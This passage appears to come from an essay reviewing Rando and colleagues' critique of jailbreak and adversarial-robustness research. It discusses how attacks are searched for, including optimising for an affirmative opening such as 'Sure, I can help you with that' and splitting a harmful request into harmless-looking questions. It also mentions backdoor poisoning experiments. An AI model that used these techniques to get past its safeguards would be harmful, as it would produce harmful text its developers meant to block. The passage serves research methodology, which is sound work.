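The search for attacks is also harder. An attacker can follow the gradient by changing pixels slightly, but words don't allow such small changes. Researchers have tried to maximise the probability that an answer begins with a phrase such as "Sure, I can help you with that", but that opening is only a rough substitute for a harmful answer. People still find better attacks by hand than programs do, according to Rando and colleagues, so a defence that survives an automatic search may be far from safe. Experiments can also be impossible to repeat because companies update their models without announcing it.

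Rando and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They reply that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Another is that newer models are already harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average, but say that the worst case has barely improved and most models still produce harmful text under attack. They take most seriously the objection that progress is slower because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security.

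Gilmer and colleagues had made the opposite complaint. They wanted more realistic attackers and less attention to one convenient benchmark. Rando and colleagues still think an attack on a vaguely defined target is worth publishing if the harm is clear and immediate. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrower, formally defined problems. Both groups ask researchers to say which purpose a paper serves.

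Rando later ran poisoning experiments with Souly and others that came close to following this recommendation, because a program could measure whether the backdoor worked. Rando and colleagues had called such experiments infeasible on leading models, where one training run can cost millions of dollars. Souly and colleagues used much smaller models.
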